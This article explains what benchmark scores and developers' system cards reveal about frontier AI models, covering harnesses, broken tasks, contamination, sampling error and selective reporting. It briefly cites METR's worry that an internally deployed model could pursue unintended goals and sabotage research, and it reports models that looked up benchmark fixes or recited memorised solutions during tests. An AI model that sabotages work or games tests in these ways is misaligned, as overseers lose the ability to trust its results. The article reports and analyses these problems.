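# What benchmark scores and developer disclosures reveal about frontier AI models

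## Frontier models, benchmarks and how release practice has changed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama families have all included such models. For most of the field's history, these companies have decided for themselves what to publish about their models, and what they disclose has varied a good deal between releases.

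Nearly every release comes with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. A benchmark-only release includes test scores but little or no process disclosure, which is information about how the developer trained the model, tested its safety, used it internally, safeguarded it and approved it.

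Much of the dispute over process disclosure concerns catastrophic risk, the chance of very large-scale harm such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. Developers address this risk in two main documents. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its capability tests, safety tests and safeguards (Google uses an older name, model card). A safety framework is a standing policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards are required. A system card can also report whether a model has reached one of these thresholds. For example, in the April 2025 card for its models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and placed neither model at the "High" threshold in any of the three risk categories that its framework tracks.

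### What developers know and what outsiders see

Development starts with pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network a very large body of text, code and often images, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Engineers save versions along the way, known as checkpoints. They know the size of the network, the make-up of the data, the computation spent and the model's log-perplexity, its average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. They may even know roughly how the run will end. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a curve to much smaller models:

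L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final error, C is the computation used in training, and c is the error that no amount of computation would remove. Shortly after the run began, the company used this curve to accurately predict GPT-4's final error from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation. Outsiders normally see nothing at this stage and often do not know that the model exists.

Post-training turns a pretrained model, which continues text, into an assistant. The developer trains the model further on example conversations, then collects ratings of its answers and uses reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely. Staff know what they told the raters, which behaviour they wanted and which attempts failed. Developers sometimes publish a statement of intent, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *Transparency and (shifting) priority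 stacks*, an Interconnects essay by a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, mentions both. Developers rarely release the data or the method. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), for example, has one sentence on post-training data.

Internal testing overlaps with training and continues up to release. Staff run benchmarks, try to provoke bad behaviour with hostile prompts (red teaming) and test whether the model could give substantial help towards a catastrophic harm (dangerous-capability evaluations). The developer has every result, including embarrassing ones, and knows how much effort went into getting the model to show the most it can do (elicitation). A low score means little without that effort. Outsiders see only a selection of the results, if any. The developer's own tests can also miss problems. According to *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article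 in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, OpenAI's tests missed the excessive flattery that a 2025 update brought to its model GPT-4o, which outside experts might have spotted.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before a public release or sometimes without one. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by the evaluation organisation METR, argues that internal deployment already puts the public at risk, because a thief could take the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended and sabotage further research. A test just before public release comes too late for any of these risks. METR grants that secrecy about a model gives some protection, but still wants developers to disclose how they manage the risks. Outsiders mostly learn of a model when the developer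 announces it, by which time the developer may have been using it internally for months.

Outsiders learn most of what they will ever know about a model through its release, when the developer publishes a table of scores and perhaps a system card, and gives access to the model itself. Anyone with access can run their own tests, but only on the finished product, not on earlier checkpoints or a version without refusal training. The release date can also be unclear, because developers label models "experimental" or "preview" when the public is already using them, and sometimes tie their documentation to a later date.

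Models keep changing after release. Interconnects describes a spring 2025 update to GPT-4o for which OpenAI's official notes were only a few sentences long and mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, by the US policy group ARI, uses the term "documentation drift" for cases where the published description stays the same while the product changes. Its main example is a revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic published better benchmark scores for it but kept the old name and did not explain what had produced the gains, and developers began calling it Claude 3.6 to avoid confusion. Product notes do not fill this gap because they are written for users. For example, the March 2026 entry for GPT-5.4 Thinking in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes an upfront plan that the user can correct while the model works.

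### From model cards to GPT-4

The practice of documenting models in a standard form owes much to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper from a group mostly at Google, presented at a conference in January 2019. It recommended that developers publish a record of one to two pages with each trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues had fairly narrow systems in mind. Their worked examples are a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments, and their main worry was that such systems make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. The template therefore has entries for intended uses, uses to avoid and test results by group. It requires much less detail about how the model was built. They noted that developers may be unable to provide information about training data, and they did not expect companies to reveal proprietary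 training techniques, so a developer could fill in a card properly and still keep the model's construction private.

OpenAI instead released GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in stages. It announced the model in February 2019 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the timetable: a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and partnered with four research institutions. One of them, Cornell University, studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation.

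The monitoring found people discussing misuse but hardly any acting on it. As the authors acknowledged, this finding is more reliable for amateurs than for professionals, because state-backed groups do not plan in public forums. Withholding GPT-2 was also a limited safeguard, since students at two universities replicated it on their own during the delay. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records a worse failure of staged release. Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

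In 2020, OpenAI disclosed much of how it trained GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and training on 300 billion tokens, of which about 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from a collection of linked web pages, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. It also gives the learning rate, the batch size and the type of chip. Outsiders can use these figures to estimate how much computation the training required. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

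"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also discloses a mistake. OpenAI had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI measured the effect, then marked or left out the scores that the bug might have inflated. The paper also discusses misuse, bias and energy use, though no developer yet had a safety framework to test a model against.

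The GPT-4 report of March 2023 disclosed far less about how OpenAI had built its model than readers had learned in 2020, but considerably more about how the model might cause harm. OpenAI stated that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the usual network design for language models), that the training text was partly public and partly licensed, and that post-training used human feedback. It cited competition and safety as reasons for giving no further detail on architecture, size, hardware, computation, data or method. The chart of the scaling curve sets GPT-4's own computation to 1, so readers can see that the forecast was good but not how large the run was. The report also includes an extensive system card, which covers risks including disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and weapons proliferation, and describes adversarial testing by outside specialists.

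### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The announcement did not contain the word "safety", according to Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, and Google published no model card with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked Google about this for *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published on 9 April. A spokesperson had told them a week earlier that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it.

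At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for significant new models more powerful than the existing frontier. Its own benchmark claims put Gemini 2.5 Pro in that class. Transformer notes that the agreement does not clearly require the report to appear on the day of release, so Google may not have technically breached it. Still, people were using the model for weeks with no report on whether it had dangerous capabilities.

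The card appeared on 16 April. Press accounts put it at six pages, though its page numbers run to seven, and the last page holds little more than a six-item list of safety measures. The largest table compares Google's model with five competitors on twelve benchmarks. A smaller one gives five safety measures as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For instance, the rate of policy violations in text was 3.6 percentage points lower. Google did not state the starting rate, so readers cannot work out how often the new model violated policy. Google disclosed even less about catastrophic risk. It listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework among the tests it had carried out, but gave no results and promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities soon.

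In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) report two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and decided to hold the results until the full launch. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was correct.

A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) includes Google's reply that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. If so, the testing process was better than critics had feared from the missing documentation, but it took five months and the lawmakers' letter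 to get a plain answer to the question raised in April.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* leads with the model's score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, which was 21.4 percentage points above GPT-4o's. The company released no system card and said it did not plan one, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

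This argument has some merit. If testers place a stronger model below every High threshold, a weaker one from the same company probably belongs there too, and testers placed o3 there within days. But the argument infers dangerous capability from rank on ordinary benchmarks, which measure something else. It also leaves out propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when free to choose. A less capable model can still comply with more harmful requests. And GPT-4.1 was stronger than GPT-4o, whose evaluation had found some risk below the threshold. Kahn and Nolan observed that nobody outside the company could say whether the improvement had put GPT-4.1 above it. OpenAI partly remedied this in May by opening a web page of selected safety results. The page covered GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*.

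### Degrees of openness

These releases all fall somewhere between "black box" and "transparent". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, but any developer could pay to test it. It published GPT-3's training method, which few could afford to reproduce. Interconnects also describes openness in general as a matter of degree, and adds that people want different things opened: the capabilities of unreleased models, the model before post-training, or the written specification for its behavior. Some material may be better shared with vetted researchers than with the general public.

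A developer can also disclose much about one subject and little about another. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) reports extensive safety evaluations before release, but its introduction describes the training only as more pretraining plus "new supervision techniques" alongside traditional ones. Meta has done nearly the reverse. It publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can run and alter them, and ARI scored Llama 3.2 well above six closed models for transparency. But the card for its successor, Llama 4, was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety researchers criticised it too. Open weights do not show whether a developer tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

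OpenAI's safety documentation was more granular by 2026 than in the spring of 2025. It issued a card for a variant, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, separate from the one for GPT-5.5, whereas Google had planned in 2025 to publish one detailed report per model family. The card compares the new model's scores with those of earlier models, using tests that OpenAI ran on the model alone, without the product's safeguards. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models can differ slightly from those it published at their launch, so comparing models within one card is a better starting point for identifying a trend than comparing across cards.

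## How a benchmark score is produced and what can change it

OpenAI's figures for an older model can differ slightly between cards because a score also depends on how the model is tested. The tester chooses the tasks, connects the model to a harness (the software around it during the test, including its prompts, tools and memory), sets how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets, grades the answers, averages the grades and decides which result to publish. A different choice at any of these steps can change the same model's score.

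### Choosing the tasks

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its makers could have written, and some selections are harder than others. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of puzzle games made by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid, gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by experimenting. ARC Prize has published some of the games and uses unpublished ones for its leaderboard. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, both times with ARC Prize's harness.

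Keeping tasks private makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but also for outsiders to check the questions. Some developers may also have access that others lack. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of mostly private mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI on the hardest part of the set, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it.

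### The harness

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same private games.

The harnesses differ in what information the model retains during a game. Each game is a long series of requests, and at each one the model receives the grid, reasons and chooses an action. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it grows too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

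OpenAI had tested retained reasoning and compaction in July, when Sol's low score puzzled its staff. They found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol had to work out the game again each turn and gradually lost its record of what it had tried. With both features, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

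ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The table gives each score and the cost of the run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
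| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores because ARC Prize gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. On that interface, the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is very large. The 99.9% supports the claim that Astra, combined with OpenAI's way of managing long conversations, can play these games about as efficiently as people can. The score depends on how many actions a player needs, and at maximum effort Astra needed fewer than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Much of the launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9%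 with Sol's 7.8%, which greatly overstates the improvement because the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this comparison.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is the better test. ARC Prize argues that a shared interface makes comparisons fair, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games without special help. OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings its models have in training and in its products. OpenAI's argument is stronger for judging what people can do with Astra, since any developer can turn those settings on. ARC Prize's is stronger for ranking models, although an identical interface may not be equally hard on all of them. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when a harness discards that reasoning. ARC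 Prize now publishes both figures and does not claim that either shows Astra is a general AI.

Other harnesses add tools as well as memory. In one that ARC Prize also tried, Astra could run code, and it wrote maze solvers and search programs for individual games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level, so large gains from harnesses are not limited to OpenAI's models.

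Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says the harness has a very large effect on scores in tests where a model acts over many steps. Simple question-and-answer tests leave less room for such effects, but their scores can still vary. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, standard software packages use different prompts and temperatures (the setting for how random a model's answers are), according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify them, because testers often do not report their prompts and temperatures.

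### Reasoning effort, attempts and cost

With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting alone, and the model did worse at low effort than at none. A developer can therefore report a much higher score by choosing the best setting. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a disclaimer from Astra's launch post: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." The scores in such a table may come from different settings, so a customer who picks one setting may not get all of them. Customers may not be able to buy the best setting at all. OpenAI raised Sol's score on its internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication, then told Forlini that the higher figure came from an effort level that is not sold to customers.

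Extra attempts also raise scores. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed within four attempts 76% of the time. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that Astra's 99.2% on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, was for success "within four attempts". By the formula, its average on a single attempt could have been as low as about 70%. Counting any success is reasonable when someone can cheaply check each answer, as with software that either works or does not. It is misleading beside a competitor's single-attempt score. Some harnesses instead run several attempts in parallel and submit the consensus, as the blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes. The result looks like a single attempt but takes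 several times the computation.

Developers sometimes show the effect of extra computation by plotting score against cost. The cost axis is usually logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the cost, often by ten. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) explains that such charts can mislead because a straight upward line looks like healthy progress even when each further gain of the same size costs ten times as much as the one before. Researchers have produced similar lines just by running a model up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer, so a straight line alone is not evidence of a better method.

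Forethought's main example is a chart comparing OpenAI's o1 and o3 models on an earlier ARC benchmark. o3 scored far higher, but its cheaper version used more than 10 times as much computation as the cheapest o1 run, and its expensive version more than 1,000 times as much. OpenAI had also trained o3 on that kind of puzzle. No two points on the chart had the same cost, so readers could not tell how much of the gain came from a better model. A fair chart would test both models over an overlapping range of costs. It would also plot actual cost, because effort settings are a poor substitute. For example, Astra's run at maximum effort with the Standard harness cost about half as much as its run with none.

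### Grading

SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, grades models automatically. Its makers collect fixes that programmers made to open-source software. They give the model the original problem description and the unfixed code, then run hidden tests on the model's fix. The programmers wrote those tests for one specific fix, so the tests can reject others that work equally well. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention. In another, the description covers one bug while the tests check for three.

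OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark because of how the problems were chosen, but the 82 make up about 16% of the 500. If no model could legitimately solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

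OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then, frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of those broken (27.4% of the 731), while panels of five engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. That estimate could be too low, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth.

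Some of the broken tasks can still be solved, but their tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass, which raises scores. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Without those tasks, their figure for broken tasks falls to about 25%, close to the upper end of an independent estimate. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, audited the entire benchmark and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

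Epoch AI found even more errors in FrontierMath. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, it had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcement, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. This makes sense, because a wrong answer key lowers every capable model's score by roughly the same amount. Scores from the old version can still help rank models, but they understate how much mathematics the models could do.

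### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model may then recall a solution instead of working one out. Developers can check for this by searching their training data for benchmark text, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Outsiders do not have the data, so they must look for signs in the model's behaviour.

One sign that a model learned about a benchmark's tasks during training is success on tasks that should be nearly impossible. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software, which suggests that the model had learned this from the software's release notes.

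OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to draw out what another model remembered, while a separate model judged the replies. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of real solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. These results prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't measure how much this raised their scores. The method can also miss contamination, since a model may have learned from a solution it cannot recite. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro.

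A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes a study by Cursor, which makes coding tools and has its own model. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor blocked the change records and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The successes with a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

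### Averaging and sampling error

Even a well-made test gives an imprecise score if it has few tasks. The usual calculation treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n tasks right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain the model's true success rate about 95% of the time. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 43 problems, so one problem is worth 2.3 percentage points. At a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/43), or about 7.6 points, and the interval runs from about 35% to 65%. Narrowing it to two points on either side would take about 2,400 problems.

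Epoch has published two of the 43 problems and normally tests models on the other 41. Astra's 97.6% therefore means 40 problems out of 41. In successive versions of Astra's launch post, Forlini found three different scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1: 87.8%, 78% and 83%, or 36, 32 and 34 problems. To compare two models, a reader can combine their standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

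If Fable 5.1 solved 34 problems, Astra led by 14.6 points with a standard error of about 6.4, and a lead that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If Fable 5.1 solved 36, Astra led by 9.8 points with a standard error of about 5.6, and the 95% interval includes zero. The formula is only approximate for scores as close to 100% as Astra's, but a difference of two problems out of 41 determined whether the lead was statistically clear.

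*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question instead of comparing their averages. This is more precise because two models usually do poorly on the same questions. In one of the paper's worked examples, it cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. The method requires results for each question, which a table of average scores does not contain.

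Miller, who works at Anthropic, also warns that the simple formula can understate the standard error. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. A model that can solve a problem in French can probably solve it in German, so the questions are not independent. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one Anthropic model's MGSM score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled.

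Models also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. In another of Miller's examples, a second run reduces the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. The remainder matters to most readers, because they want to know about mathematics or coding in general and not just those exact questions. A small standard error also does not rule out faulty grading or contamination, which affect large tests as much as small ones.

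### Choosing what to publish

The developer chooses which of its results to publish, and may revise them later. Forlini compared archived copies of Astra's launch post and found that several figures had changed. The reported hallucination rate, or how often Astra makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. An early draft listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The live post listed 99.99%, which is close to ARC Prize's result at high effort.

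OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points between runs and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected that developers rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. They also noted that Astra's system card does not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, found late changes unsurprising because model versions and test settings often keep changing until the last days before a launch. Some edits favoured Astra, but others raised the scores of Anthropic's models. Archived pages do not show how many runs OpenAI made, so they cannot confirm or rule out the researchers' suspicion.

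A 2025 dispute concerned similar selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test several variants privately and release only the one they preferred. Meta had tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

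Picking the highest of several noisy ratings produces an inflated figure even when the variants are equally good. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The 17-point gap was within the margins of error of about 20 points, so the experiment illustrates the problem but does not measure its average size. As a rough estimate, margins of that size imply a standard error of about 10 points, so the highest rating among 27 identical variants would average about 20 points above their true rating.

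The authors acknowledged that most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena replied that it published a rating only for the model that a developer released. Willison objected that the developer could still choose which variant to release after seeing all the ratings. According to The Decoder, LMArena also disputed that testing more variants automatically brings an advantage and said it tried to meet every developer's request for testing. LMArena's best argument, made in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, is that new votes keep arriving after release, so the bias from picking a lucky variant soon disappears.

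This is correct as far as luck is concerned, but LMArena had been announcing ratings once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. The first published rating could therefore include the votes that had led the developer to choose the variant. LMArena promised to label such ratings "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only for developers that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel.

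New votes also do not correct for a variant tailored to the voters. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta's entry for Llama 4 was a version customised to appeal to human raters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the version that Meta had released. Singh and colleagues tested such tailoring by raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

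Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs for leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most agreed closely, so these cases do not mean that developers' figures are generally inflated. However, GPQA is fairly simple to run, and newer tests that involve tools and long tasks leave more choices to the tester.

### What a score must state

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards with about 476,000 words between them and found few results that allowed a direct comparison between developers. Even where two cards used the same benchmark, the effort, harness or choice of tasks often differed. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know:

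- the exact version of the model, and whether customers can use it;
- the version of the benchmark, which part of it the tester used and how many tasks that part contains;
- the prompts, the tools, any internet access and what the model could remember between steps;
- the reasoning effort, the limits on tokens and time, and the cost of the run;
- the number of attempts at each task, and whether the score counts the first answer, the best one or a consensus;
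- how the tester graded the answers, and what share of the tasks is known to be faulty;
- whether the developer had access to the tasks or trained on similar ones, and how it checked for contamination;
- the standard error, with an allowance for related questions, and the question-by-question difference where the claim is that one model beats another;
- who ran the test, and whether competitors' scores come from the same set-up;
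- how many variants, settings and runs the developer tried before choosing this result, and what changed if it later revised the figure.

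## What public scores reveal about capabilities

Benchmark scores are still the best public evidence of what a model can do, mainly because readers can use many of them together. A faulty answer key or an unusual harness distorts the results of one test, but if a model beats its predecessor on thirty tests created by different groups, the most likely explanation is that it is better.

Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. A larger network, more data and more computation improve a model's predictions on all kinds of text, so a model that gets better at chemistry usually gets better at law and programming too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from dozens of tests and found that models' overall capability rises roughly with the logarithm of the computation used to train them. It also cites an analysis by Greg Burnham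 of Epoch AI, in which two factors accounted for most of the variation in scores. The first was general capability. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", was strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's models.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The method of Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind paid for the research. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

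score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is steep when all the tasks are about equally hard. Scores follow a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

An invented example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose three benchmarks all have a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of the easy one to 0. The formula then rearranges to C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)).

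- Model X scores 73% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 1. It scores 50% on the medium one, whose difficulty must therefore also be 1.
- Model Y takes only the medium and hard benchmarks. It scores 73% on the medium one, so its capability is 2, and 27% on the hard one, whose difficulty is therefore 3.
- Model Z takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 3.

X and Z share no test, but Z comes out two units ahead, and the formula predicts that Z would score about 95% on the easy benchmark.

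Real results never fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the values at once, choosing those that came closest to matching 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Only the difference between C and D affects the scores, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, to 0. The published index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

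A formula with one number per model predicts scores fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Its errors have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. This makes the index a better guide to general capability than to any particular skill. It also has the faults of the tests it uses, and Ho and colleagues think their selection probably favours mathematics and reasoning.

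### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. The logistic curve shows why this happens. With a slope of 1, the same improvement in capability has very different effects on the score depending on where the model starts:

| Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain from one more unit of capability |
|---|---|---|
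| −4 | 1.8% | 2.9 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 15.0 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.1 points |

If the benchmark has 100 questions, a one-unit difference in capability between two models in the middle of the range separates their scores by about 3.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. At the top, the same difference in capability produces a gap of about 0.7 standard errors, which is hard to tell from noise. GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the tested problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, so that tier could not show whether a later model was slightly or vastly better.

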